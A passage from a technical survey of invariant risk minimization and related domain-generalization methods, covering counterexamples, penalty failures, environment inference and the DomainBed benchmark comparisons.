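A third training environment with mᵉ = (1, 1) would expose the problem, because the coefficient of the sum would be 2 there. No other combination that includes the environment-dependent features would pass in all three environments either.

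In general, a weighted sum of the k features, with weights p, looks stable if p·mᵉ/vᵉ has the same value in every training environment. Each of the E environments adds one equation in the k weights, so a solution exists whenever E is at most k and the vectors mᵉ are linearly independent. This problem does not arise in Colored MNIST because it has two training environments and only one environment-dependent feature, colour.

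With 100 environment-dependent features and 10 environments, the representation can keep 91 dimensions of them (100 + 1 − 10). In 90 of these dimensions, the features carry no information about the label in any training environment, so the best final rule gives them zero weight everywhere. Only the remaining dimension affects the predictions, but as the example shows, that one dimension can be enough to ruin the predictor. The count of 91 therefore measures how little the constraint removes, not how heavily the predictor relies on what remains.

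A predictor can even ignore the stable features, as in the second row of the table, and still beat the best classifier on Z₁ in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated environments with random means to see how many were needed to prevent this. With unit noise variance, the answer was roughly the number of environment-dependent features minus the number of stable ones, or about 90 environments for 100 environment-dependent features and 10 stable ones.

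The result improves on the original IRM theorem in that the required number of environments no longer depends on the number of input columns. If 10 stable and 100 environment-dependent features determine an image of 784 pixels, the original theorem requires 853 environments for a representation of rank 10, and the new one requires 101. But few datasets have even 101 environments, and nobody knows how many environment-dependent features a real photograph has.

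Rosenfeld and colleagues also trained IRM on simulated data with three stable and six environment-dependent features. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy with the stable features and almost 100% with the others. With fewer than six environments, IRM performed much like ERM and failed when the researchers reversed the environment-dependent relations. With more than six, it came close to the best classifier that uses only the stable features. With exactly six, it did so only in some runs. The researchers had to tune the penalty weight and learning rate carefully because training often collapsed to the ERM solution.

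Some later methods penalize differences in risk between environments instead of differences in the best final rule, but they have the same weakness. In the example, the sum is 98% accurate in both training environments, so its risk is the same in both.

### A nonlinear predictor that only looks invariant

A nonlinear predictor can follow different rules in different regions, so counting equations no longer works. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that exploits this freedom:

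1. Around the mean of Z₂ for each label in each training environment, draw a ball of radius √(ε·k·vᵉ), where ε is a number greater than 1.
2. If an input's Z₂ lies inside any of these balls, predict from Z₁ alone.
3. Otherwise, predict from all the features with the rule that ERM would learn.

Nearly every training example lies inside a ball. The squared distance between an example's Z₂ and its mean is a sum of k squared noise terms, so with many features it rarely strays far from its average, k·vᵉ. With 1,000 features and unit variance, a typical distance is √1,000, or about 31.6. For ε = 1.5 the radius is √1,500, or about 38.7. The share of training data outside the balls is at most

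exp(−k·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8) = exp(−1,000 × 0.25/8) = exp(−31.25)

which is about 3 in 10¹⁴. A training set of a billion examples would have at most a 1 in 37,000 chance of containing even one such example. If it contains none, this predictor and the best classifier on Z₁ make identical predictions on the whole training set. They therefore have the same training loss and the same IRM penalty, and a held-out sample from the same environments would almost certainly not separate them either.

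New environments can easily fall outside the balls. Suppose the mean of each of the 1,000 features in a new environment is one standard deviation away from its mean for either label in every training environment. The squared distance from a new example to any of the old means is then about 1,000 from the shift plus 1,000 from the noise. This is well above the limit of 1,500, so the predictor applies the ERM rule to almost every new example. The general theorem requires a somewhat larger shift. If the new environment also reverses the relation between Z₂ and the label strongly enough, the theorem implies that the error rate is above 97.5% minus a term that becomes negligible for distant environments.

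### What the nonlinear theorem proves

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and nearly minimizes IRM's objective. It does not show that training finds it.

Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the objective will often favour this predictor over the truly invariant one. Let p be the share of data outside the balls. Using the ERM rule on that data lowers the average loss by an amount proportional to p and adds a penalty proportional to p², so the reduction exceeds the penalty when p is tiny. But a difference of around one part in 10¹⁴ is far too small to affect training. Which predictor a network learns would depend on its architecture, its starting point and the optimizer, which the theorem does not cover.

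The same construction works against every other training method, because changing a good predictor's outputs outside the balls gives another predictor that fits the training data equally well. Christiansen and colleagues' result about arbitrary continuous functions has a similar basis. The theorem is therefore best read as showing that a low IRM objective does not guarantee good performance in new environments without an assumption about which functions training tends to produce, or about how far new environments can be from old ones.

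### An optimality theorem and its main assumption

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a positive result for nonlinear models. They divide the input into X₁ and X₂ and allow every environment in which P(Y|X₁) has its usual form, so X₂ can be related to the label in any way at all. They also use a stricter version of IRM's constraint, which requires the whole distribution of Y given the features to be the same in all training environments, and not just its mean. For the squared loss, every exact solution of IRM's two-level problem then minimizes the worst-case risk under four conditions:

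- Every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all environments.
- The training environments together cover every possible value of X₁.
- The representation has more dimensions than X₁.
- The probability density of Y given X₁ is continuous.

The proof has three steps:

1. As Rojas-Carulla and colleagues showed, predicting the mean of Y given X₁ minimizes the worst-case risk.
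2. A representation that is invariant across all environments can depend only on X₁. Suppose it gave different outputs for two values of X₂ at the same X₁. One environment could pair the first value with high labels and the second with low ones, and another environment could do the opposite. The same output would then mean different things in the two environments, which contradicts invariance.
3. By the first condition, IRM therefore chooses among functions of X₁. The best of these on the training data is the mean of Y given X₁, and the training data cover all values of X₁.

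The theorem depends mostly on the first condition, which the linear counterexample essentially violates. In that example, the sum of two features is invariant in training but not elsewhere. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that the condition does not hold in general, and that nobody has found which training environments would ensure it in their setting. Their theorem thus shows that IRM's objective is the right one if the training environments already reveal every instability, but not how to collect such environments.

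The theorem is also consistent with the nonlinear counterexample, because the predictor that switches rules outside the balls violates the constraint by a tiny amount and so is not an exact solution. Requiring the training environments to cover all values of the features would not exclude this predictor, since normal noise already makes every value possible. But a finite sample cannot distinguish an exact solution from one that is wrong on 3 in 10¹⁴ examples.

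For classification, Toyota and Fukumizu replace the continuity condition with a requirement that at least two labels be possible at every value of X₁. The cow and camel problem does not meet this requirement, because the animal's shape determines the label.

### When the stable features determine the label

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) study this excluded case in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They call stable features fully informative if the rest of the input gives no further information about the label, and they think this holds for most human-labelled datasets. Invariance is then a weaker constraint, because a predictor that makes no errors in any training environment is optimal in all of them.

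Their example has a stable feature that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and always equals the label. A second feature agrees with the stable one at different rates in different environments, for example 90% of the time in one and 80% in another. A rule that predicts 1 when the stable feature plus half the second feature exceeds 0.75 is right for all four combinations of values, so it satisfies IRM's constraint when the loss is the error rate. Even infinitely many environments of this kind would not exclude the rule.

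Whether this rule is harmful depends on the support, the set of values the features can take. If the second feature is always 0 or 1, the rule never errs, however the frequencies change. But if that feature takes the value 10 in a new environment, the rule predicts 1 even when the stable feature is 0. Ahuja and colleagues study linear classification where the stable features are bounded and a gap in them separates the classes. They prove that ERM and IRM both succeed if new environments contain only combinations of feature values seen in training, but can both fail if the environment-dependent features leave their training range.

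If the stable features leave their training range, no classification algorithm can guarantee success. Suppose there are two stable features and the true label depends only on the sign of the first. In training, the first is always near 3 or −3, and the second lies between −1 and 1, so the sign of their sum gives the same labels as the true rule. The two rules disagree at the point (1, −2), but the training data fit both equally well. Linear regression does not have this problem, because exact numerical labels determine the slope of a line, while class labels only indicate which side of a boundary each point is on.

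### The information-bottleneck repair

To handle the case where only the environment-dependent features leave their range, Ahuja and colleagues add an information-bottleneck constraint. Among the accurate predictors that satisfy IRM's constraint, they choose the one whose output has the lowest entropy, a measure of how much information it contains. In the example, the stable feature has an entropy of 1 bit, and both features together have about 1.47 bits when they agree 90% of the time. The stable feature alone gives perfect accuracy, so the chosen predictor doesn't use the other one.

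Minimizing entropy alone can select the wrong feature. Suppose the label depends on whether two fair coin tosses match, with some noise, and an environment-dependent feature copies the label more reliably than the coins predict it. The coins have 2 bits of entropy and the copy has 1, so the bottleneck would select the copy. IRM's constraint excludes the copy because its reliability changes between environments. The combined method needs both constraints to handle both cases. Since entropy is hard to minimize directly, in practice the method adds the variance of the model's output to the IRMv1 objective as a second penalty.

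The guarantee also assumes that, in the training data, each environment-dependent feature is a fixed linear function of the stable features plus bounded noise with mean zero. Using such a feature adds noise to the output, which the bottleneck penalizes. The stable features must still fall within their training range in new environments.

On a synthetic test with fully informative features and three environments, ERM had an error rate of 42% and IRM 45%, while IRM combined with the bottleneck and the bottleneck alone both had 0%. With six environments, the bottleneck alone had 2%, but the combined method had 43%. This is a practical weakness because, in theory, the combined method is the one to use when nobody knows whether the stable features are fully informative. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would help where the combined method falls behind.

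They also find that ordinary gradient descent eventually removes the unwanted feature in the first example, but slowly. By the time the bottleneck has cut that feature's weight to 0.1% of the stable feature's, ordinary training still leaves it at 9% or more. This result addresses what training actually finds, which the nonlinear counterexample leaves open, but it covers only a model with two features.

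### Methods that need fewer environments

IRM compares only the best final rule in each environment, while other methods compare more of the data's distribution and can learn more from each environment. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) starts with a procedure for linear mixtures of features. It computes the average input for one label in each environment, finds the directions in which these averages differ, removes those directions, and trains an ordinary classifier on what is left.

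This procedure still needs more than k environments. In the two-environment example above, the averages (2, 1) and (1, 2) differ only in the direction (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves the sum of the two features, the same misleading combination that IRM accepts.

Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, prove that also comparing covariances can reduce the number of environments required to a constant, however many features there are. If the noise variance of both environment-dependent features were 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, this difference would identify both at once. If the variance didn't change, as in the original example, comparing covariances would add no information.

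*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) allows the environment-dependent features to have more complicated covariances, provided these contain some random variation. The method divides the training environments into groups. In each round, it keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances match within a new group and discards the rest. A misleading combination may match by chance in one group but is unlikely to match again in the next.

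The number of environments this method needs grows only with the logarithm of k, so doubling the number of features adds roughly a fixed number of environments. ERM and IRM need more than k environments in the same model. Chen and colleagues mention a simpler algorithm that needs only a constant number, but they consider it extremely brittle because it depends heavily on the exact model.

These savings require the distribution of the stable features given the label to be the same in every environment. This is a stronger kind of stability than IRM requires, which is only that the mean of the label given the features be the same. In Arjovsky and colleagues' three-variable example, the variance of the cause X₁ given Y rises from 5 to 10 when v rises from 10 to 20, so a method that matches covariances would discard X₁, although IRM keeps it.

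A different approach is to assume that the training environments are a random sample from the family of environments where the model will be used. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) ask how many environments are enough for a model to perform reasonably well throughout the family. That number depends on the domain shattering dimension, which measures the complexity of the learning problem across environments. This approach avoids assumptions about causal structure, but its guarantee would not cover a hospital that differs systematically from those in the sample.

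Some restriction on the family of environments is still necessary. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) finds that the usual argument for generalizing from observed environments to new ones fails when the environments can be arbitrary. Learning becomes possible with enough environments if the inputs for each label are normally distributed, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model.

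Most of these theorems also assume unlimited data within each environment. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) replaces this assumption with conditions under which a finite number of examples per environment is enough.

### Bounds based on distance between environments

Instead of requiring exact stability, one can limit how far a new environment may differ from the training environments. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, prove a bound of this kind. With high probability, the risk in a new environment is at most

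largest training risk + L·d + estimation error

Here L limits how sharply the final predictor can respond to changes in the features. The causal distance d is the largest difference between the mechanisms of the new environment and those of the nearest training environment. The estimation error shrinks with more data but also includes a term for any remaining violation of invariance.

The user cannot calculate d before seeing the new environment. The bound can also be very loose in the cases that invariance should handle best. In the earlier example where X₂ ← β·Y + noise, changing β from 10 to −200 creates a large causal distance because one mechanism has changed completely, but the error of the predictor that uses only X₁ stays at 1.

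Behnam and Wang also point out that enforcing the wrong kind of invariance can discard useful information. The kind to expect depends on the causal structure, as it does with covariate shift and label shift.

Their method measures how badly a representation violates each of three kinds of invariance and mainly enforces the one with the smallest violation. On five tests built from published causal networks, it chose the right kind in 75% to 95% of runs. On a version of Colored MNIST, it reached 45.2% accuracy when the link between colour and label reversed, compared with 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM. This is below chance, even though the researchers used test accuracy to choose the penalty weight.

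### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, separate what a predictor must do to generalize from what would be enough. They assume that the training environments cover all values of the stable features and that the input determines the distribution of the label. A predictor that is optimal in every environment must then meet two necessary conditions:

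- It is optimal in every training environment.
- Its representation keeps all the information that the input contains about the stable features.

A predictor that is optimal in every training environment will generalize to new ones if its representation depends only on the stable features, if the training environments cover every combination of stable and environment-dependent features, or if the predictor remains optimal after every change to the inputs that leaves the stable features unchanged, such as replacing the background of a photograph.

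Nobody can verify these further conditions with only a few training environments. Vuong and colleagues argue that methods designed to promote them can do harm by discarding information about the stable features, because keeping that information is a necessary condition. For example, a method that makes features look alike in photographs and sketches might remove details of shape that it needs in a third style. They find that ensembles, which combine several models, encourage a representation to keep more of this information.

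Their first necessary condition depends on their causal diagram, in which the stable features are fully informative, but this is not true in the example with X₂ ← β·Y + noise. Predicting from X₁ has the smallest worst-case risk there, but its training error is 1, compared with 0.18 for ERM. A user who required optimality in every training environment would therefore reject it.

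## Why a training penalty may fail to measure invariance

IRM can fail even when the training environments are varied enough to identify an invariant predictor. The penalty that IRMv1 uses in place of the exact constraint can be zero for a predictor that relies on environment-dependent features.

### A stable bit and an unstable bit

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the Colored MNIST problem to two bits. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first bit, X₁, stands for the digit's shape and differs from Y 10% of the time in every environment. The second bit, X₂, stands for colour and differs from Y 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% at test. The loss is half the squared error.

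Exact IRM predicts 0.8·X₁, the mean of Y given X₁. The table compares it with ERM and with the linear relaxation behind IRMv1, in which the final rule can only multiply the model's output by a number. IRMv1 approaches this relaxation as the penalty weight λ grows. The table shows outputs for X₁ = +1, and reversing both bits reverses the sign of each output.

| Predictor | Output, bits agree | Output, bits differ | Loss, X₂ wrong 20% | Loss, X₂ wrong 25% | Loss, X₂ wrong 90% |
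|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

(The paper gives ERM's test loss as 0.28, but the outputs in the table imply 0.30.)

The linear relaxation relies on X₂ even more than ERM does, so raising λ increases the test loss. All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, which follow X₁ and are right 90% of the time in every environment. The predictors differ only in confidence, so the failure matters only if somebody uses the outputs as probabilities.

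### Why a zero derivative does not imply a stable relation

Exact IRM requires the mean of Y to be the same in every environment at each value of the features. The relaxation requires only that rescaling all the outputs by a common factor would not reduce the risk in any environment. For the squared loss, this means that E[f·(f − Y)] = 0 in each environment. This is an average over all outputs, so errors at different outputs can cancel.

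Let a be the output when the bits agree and b the output when they differ. The condition holds in two environments with different error rates for X₂ if and only if

0.9a² + 0.1b² = 0.9a − 0.1b  and  0.8(a² − b²) = a − b

The second equation holds if a = b, which leads to the exact IRM predictor or the constant 0. But it also holds if a + b = 1.25, and the first equation then gives 0.956 and 0.294, in either order. The relaxation picks the order with the lower training loss. Its outputs do not have a stable relation to the label:

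| X₂ wrong | Mean of Y when the output is 0.96 | Mean of Y when the output is 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 25% | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.98 |

In every row, the higher output is too high and the lower one is too low, and these errors cancel exactly in the derivative. The error rate of X₂ does not appear in the two equations, so the predictor has zero penalty in all environments of this kind. Adding training environments doesn't help if X₂ is wrong less than 28% of the time in all of them.

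The original Colored MNIST test could not reveal this problem because the extra solutions exist only if the stable bit is wrong less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the time. In that test, it was wrong 25% of the time. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with the new error rates, IRMv1 lost its advantage and had about the same test loss as ERM, although the exact solutions would do worse than ERM. The failure became clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately.

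### Penalties that compare environments directly

One fix is to allow a final rule that is more than a single multiplier. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) treats training as a game. Each environment has its own final rule, the model combines these rules into one predictor, and training adjusts each rule in turn to reduce the risk in its own environment. At an equilibrium, no such adjustment reduces that risk further. The paper proves that the equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors, even for nonlinear models. In its experiments, accuracy was similar to or better than IRM's and varied much less between runs. But a predictor that is invariant only across the training environments is also an equilibrium, so the method still needs varied environments.

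Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure to the form of the constraint. For the squared loss, IRMv1 requires E[f·Y] = E[f²] in each environment. Both sides can change from one environment to the next, so the constraint doesn't force either to be invariant. Their method, MRI, reverses the conditioning by requiring the mean output given the label to be the same in every environment. Its practical version requires E[f·Y] to be equal across environments.

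In the two-bit example, E[f·Y] is a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1), where β is the error rate of X₂. This is the same for two different values of β only if a = b, so MRI recovers 0.8·X₁. Huh and Baidya prove that, for linear models, MRI removes all environment-dependent features if the environments are varied enough and outnumber those features.

Another test of MRI used coloured digits with a stable feature that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. When the constraints were enforced with a more stable method than the usual penalty, MRI had a test loss of 0.29 and IRMv1 had 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a model trained on data where colour was uninformative. MRI and IRMv1 had almost equal accuracies, 90% and 91%, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the difference. On two collections of real photographs, including the camera-trap pictures, neither method improved significantly on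 ERM.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a third approach, risk extrapolation, in 2021. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) explains that risk is linear in the data distribution, so a weighted average of the training risks is the risk on a mixture of the training environments. Negative weights imitate environments beyond those mixtures. If the risks are 0.1 and 0.2, for example, weights of −1 and 2 give 0.3. Minimizing the worst such weighted sum favours predictors whose risks are equal across the training environments. A simpler version, V-REx, adds the variance of the training risks to the loss as a penalty.

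With a large enough weight, this penalty also solves the two-bit example. The relaxation's predictor has training losses of 0.15 and 0.17, while 0.8·X₁ has a loss of 0.18 in both environments, the lowest of any predictor whose two losses are equal.

Requiring equal risk across environments can also help where exact IRM selects a poor predictor. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two invariant predictors, 0.3·X₁ and 0.3·X₂. The first always has a loss of 0.47. The second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative throughout training, the second has the lower training loss and IRM selects it, but its loss can rise to almost 0.50 in other environments. A penalty on the variance of risk across environments would favour the first if θ differed between the training environments.

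MRI and V-REx both assume more than IRM does. In Arjovsky and colleagues' three-variable example, the noise variance v rises from 10 to 20 between environments. For the causal predictor X₁, E[X₁·Y] and the risk both equal v, so they change too. MRI penalizes the change in E[X₁·Y] and V-REx penalizes the change in risk, while IRM accepts the causal predictor.

### Small samples and the choice of penalty weight

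With finite data, even a stable relation looks slightly different in each environment. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the stable bit was wrong 25% of the time and the unstable bit 10%, 20% and 30%. They changed these rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. Only the constant prediction 0 still satisfied the relaxed constraint exactly. IRMv1 gave similar results on the original and altered environments while λ was small, but above some value of λ it switched abruptly to predicting 0 on the altered ones.

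Choosing λ is therefore difficult. In the three-variable example, even λ = 1,000 left a harmful weight on X₂, but a large λ can make the model useless when data are limited. Kamath and colleagues suggest that λ could increase with the sample size, but they know of no principled way to set it.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) sets the penalty weight λ during training. A small neural network computes λ from the model's parameters. Training adjusts this network to increase the penalty term while adjusting the model to reduce the total loss. The method builds on an interpretation of the IRM penalty as a total variation, which measures how much a function changes over its domain. One version of the penalty uses the absolute size of the derivative, whereas IRMv1 uses its square.

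On five datasets with known environments, the learned weight gave better average and worst-case results than a fixed one in every comparison. Most gains were small. In smile recognition, for example, the learned weight raised the squared-derivative version's accuracy in the worst test environment from 74.1% to 75.5%. The approach also has a theoretical weakness, because the penalty is never negative. Increasing λ therefore can't reduce the penalty term, and only the limits on the weight network's parameters keep λ finite. A learned weight also can't exclude the wrong predictor in the two-bit example, because that predictor's penalty is zero at any weight.

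### Networks that fit every training example

Lin found that the penalty nearly vanishes when a network fits every training example. This follows from a general bound that Yoshida and Slavakis prove. If the total training risk is at most δ, the squared derivative in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how quickly the derivative can change. This is because the loss cannot fall below zero, so when it is close to zero its slope must be small unless the slope can flatten very quickly.

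Suppose a classifier gives every correct label log-odds of 10, or a probability of 99.995%. Its cross-entropy is about 0.00005. The squared derivative used in the penalty is about 0.0000002, so even with λ = 100,000, the penalty adds only about 0.02 to the loss in each environment. The classifier could have reached this confidence by recognizing animals, backgrounds or individual photographs.

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that changing the penalty cannot solve this problem in general. In their model, each input is a long list of numbers:

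x = y·(μ_c + θ·μ_s) + noise

The label y is +1 or −1. The direction μ_c carries the stable signal and μ_s the environment-dependent one, whose strength θ varies between −1 and 1. The learner sees two training environments, one with θ = 1, and must choose a linear classifier. If the second environment does not reverse the environment-dependent signal too strongly, there are versions of this model in which each of the following holds with probability at least 99%:

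- Some algorithm finds a classifier with a worst-case error rate as close to zero as desired.
- A simple average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, separates the training data perfectly.
- Any classifier that an algorithm learns from the data, and that separates them with at least a chosen margin, has a worst-case error rate of at least 50%.

The margin is the distance by which the classifier gets each example right, and the result holds for arbitrarily small positive margins. It holds because there are far more dimensions than examples, so the noise in each example points in a direction almost unrelated to the noise in the others. To fit an example with certainty, a classifier has to include some of that example in its weights, which also brings in the example's environment-dependent signal. If the classifier weights μ_s at least as heavily as μ_c, some negative θ makes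 the two signals cancel, and its predictions are no better than chance.

In these cases, the classifier μ_c is invariant and fits all the training data, but no algorithm can reliably distinguish it from the other classifiers that fit. The theorem covers linear classifiers and shows that such failures can occur, not that they occur in every large network.

Simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other showed the same pattern. In low dimensions, IRMv1, V-REx and three other methods had lower worst-case error than ERM. As the number of dimensions grew, these methods fitted the training data perfectly, their advantage shrank, and IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM.

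Wald and colleagues fix this in two stages. They first fit one classifier per environment on half of the data, then use the other half to choose two weights for combining the classifiers. The weights must give positive examples the same average score in both environments. If θ is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, the two classifiers are roughly μ_c + μ_s and μ_c + 0.5μ_s. Subtracting half of the first from the second leaves 0.5μ_c, which removes the environment-dependent signal. The second stage avoids the overfitting problem because two weights cannot fit hundreds of examples perfectly.

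They also tested a version of this method on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The aim was to make the rate of missed positives equal across backgrounds. A penalty added to ordinary training stopped working once the model had about 1,000 features and could fit all the data. In the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap between backgrounds by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

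Yoshida and Slavakis change the penalty instead. They square the derivative for each example before averaging, so errors on different examples cannot cancel. This also makes the penalty linear in the data distribution, so they can extrapolate it as Krueger and colleagues extrapolated risk. In a simulation with two similar training environments, the error in the causal coefficients fell by up to 72%. On four image datasets, the better of their two versions averaged 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for IRMv1.

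When labels are noisy, the new penalty is positive even for the correct predictor. In the two-bit example, it equals 0.23 for the correct predictor, 0.8·X₁, but 0 for a predictor that always outputs 0. It is also close to zero when a network fits every example, because each example's derivative is then close to zero.

### Features that identify the environment

A feature that never takes the same value in two environments trivially meets IRM's condition. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that a network can exploit this when the environment itself predicts the label.

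In their version of the coloured digits, 90% of the labels are positive in the first training environment and 10% in the second. A model that predicted labels from the environment alone would therefore be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for one that used only the shape. The environment-only model would also satisfy IRM's condition.

The network can use colour to predict the environment. Positive examples are usually green in the first environment and blue in the second, and negative examples are usually red in both. A parameter ρ sets how often examples in each group have their usual colour. At ρ = 0.9, predicting the environment from colour is correct 88% of the time. In the test environment, most positive examples are red, so the learned rule fails. IRM's test accuracy dropped sharply once ρ exceeded 0.75, and balancing the two labels within each environment did not prevent this.

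Guo and colleagues add a second penalty that makes the distribution of the features for each label overlap across environments. A feature that only identifies the environment cannot meet this requirement. They report a significant improvement over IRM when ρ is high. But like MRI, their method can penalize a true cause whose distribution changes between environments.

### Learning without environment labels

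All these methods require a record of which environment each example came from. Many datasets lack one, so some researchers have tried to infer the environments. One method, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), first trains an ordinary model. It then divides the data into groups so that the relation between that model's predictions and the label differs as much as possible from group to group, and applies invariant learning to these groups. This works if the ordinary model relies mainly on environment-dependent features.

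Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that inputs and labels alone cannot reveal which features are stable. Suppose that in the pooled data, X₁ matches the label 75% of the time and X₂ 85% of the time, with independent errors. Two different processes could have produced these data:

| Process | X₁ matches the label | X₂ matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ is stable | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
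| X₂ is stable | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% |

With equal amounts of data from the two environments, both processes give the same pooled distribution. An algorithm given only this distribution must treat the two processes identically, so it cannot be right about both. Lin and colleagues prove that a similar alternative exists for any such dataset. With environment labels, IRM can distinguish the two processes.

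They built both cases from coloured digits. In the first, shape was stable, and in the second, colour was. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Environment labels | Shape stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL succeeded in the first case because its assumption about which feature ERM would rely on more was correct, and it failed in the second because the same assumption was wrong.

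Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses extra information about each example, such as the time or place of its collection. It learns to divide the data by this information in the way that makes the invariance penalty as large as possible, while training the model to keep the penalty small. Under some technical assumptions, ZIN selects the right features if and only if two conditions hold. First, the relation between the stable features and the label must be the same in every group, for any division based on the extra information. Second, for each environment-dependent feature, at least one such division must produce groups in which the feature's relation to the label differs.

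The first condition rules out extra information that directly causes the label or results from it. In identifying types of land cover from satellite data, ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy in Africa using location and 62.5% using climate, which helps to predict land cover. ERM reached 58.3%. The second condition requires enough extra information. In a smile-recognition task where smiling was correlated with gender, ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one extra attribute, the same as ERM's, and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% when the researchers supplied gender.

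The results of these comparisons depend heavily on the set-up. Lin and colleagues found that EIIL reached 50.5% in the worst environment of the smile task, well below ZIN with seven attributes. Wang and colleagues later ran a similar comparison using features from a pretrained network, and EIIL scored higher, with 72.4% against 60.3% for ZIN.

### When the shared optimum ignores the label's meaning

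All environments can share an optimum for training objectives other than IRM's, but the shared optimum may not be informative about prediction. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, study an objective that spreads out the features as a whole while keeping those of each class compact. They require, by analogy with IRM, that a single coding operator (a linear map applied to the features) be optimal for this objective in every environment.

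In one example, one feature always equals the label and another usually does. A representation based only on the second feature exactly meets the requirement that the same operator be optimal in every environment, even if that feature's reliability differs between environments. Suppose the feature matches the label 99% of the time in training and 1% of the time at test. The two classes swap places but remain equally compact and well separated, so the same operator is still optimal. However, the error rate of a classifier trained on this representation rises from 1% to 99%.

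The misleading representation can come arbitrarily close to the best possible training score, but does not reach it if every combination of feature values occurs in training. Zhou and colleagues do not show that gradient descent would find this representation in this model. But a network they trained with the objective on the Waterbirds dataset correctly classified only 10.9% of water birds on land backgrounds.

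The second feature would fail IRM's own condition if its reliability differed between training environments, because the mean label given that feature would change. Zhou and colleagues also show that if label frequencies stay the same and the distribution of the features given each label changes by at most ρ in total variation (the largest change in the probability of any event), no fixed classifier's error rate can change by more than ρ. In the example, ρ is 0.98, which equals the increase in the error rate.

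## Whether causal and invariant methods help on real data

Much of the evidence for invariant methods comes from simulations or from images that researchers altered to contain a misleading feature. On unaltered real data, ordinary training has usually matched or beaten these methods. Researchers disagree about whether the problem is with the methods or the tests.

### DomainBed and WILDS

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight other algorithms under identical conditions. Earlier results were hard to compare because each team used its own networks, datasets and tuning. The paper's test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each divided into environments. Two consist of altered handwritten digits, including Colored MNIST. The other five consist of ordinary pictures and include Beery and colleagues' camera-trap photographs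 and PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects.

In each collection, they held out one environment, trained on the others and tested on the held-out one, repeating this for every environment. The competing methods were IRM, Group DRO (which gives more weight to environments with larger errors) and six others, four of which make the features statistically similar across environments. They ran each algorithm with 20 random settings per held-out environment. With three repetitions of the whole study, they trained 45,900 networks.

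Somebody then has to pick one of the 20 models, and the hidden environment is supposed to be unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

1. Pick the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.
2. Leave out each training environment in turn, and pick the settings that do best on the environment left out.
3. Pick the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test environment. They call this the oracle rule and don't consider it a valid way to compare methods.

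The table gives average accuracy in the hidden environments.

| Selection rule | ERM, all collections | IRM, all collections | Best rival, all collections | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test environment (oracle) | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

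No other method beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. IRM beat ERM only under the oracle rule, and only because of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0%, compared with 70.7% for ERM.

The Colored MNIST columns show why the selection rule matters so much. The first rule tends to reject the models that IRM is meant to produce, a problem that also arises in choosing λ. The oracle rule finds them, but it needs labelled examples from the new environment, which the model is supposed to handle without any. The first rule also assumes that new environments resemble the training ones, and the second assumes that both come from the same pool. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete.

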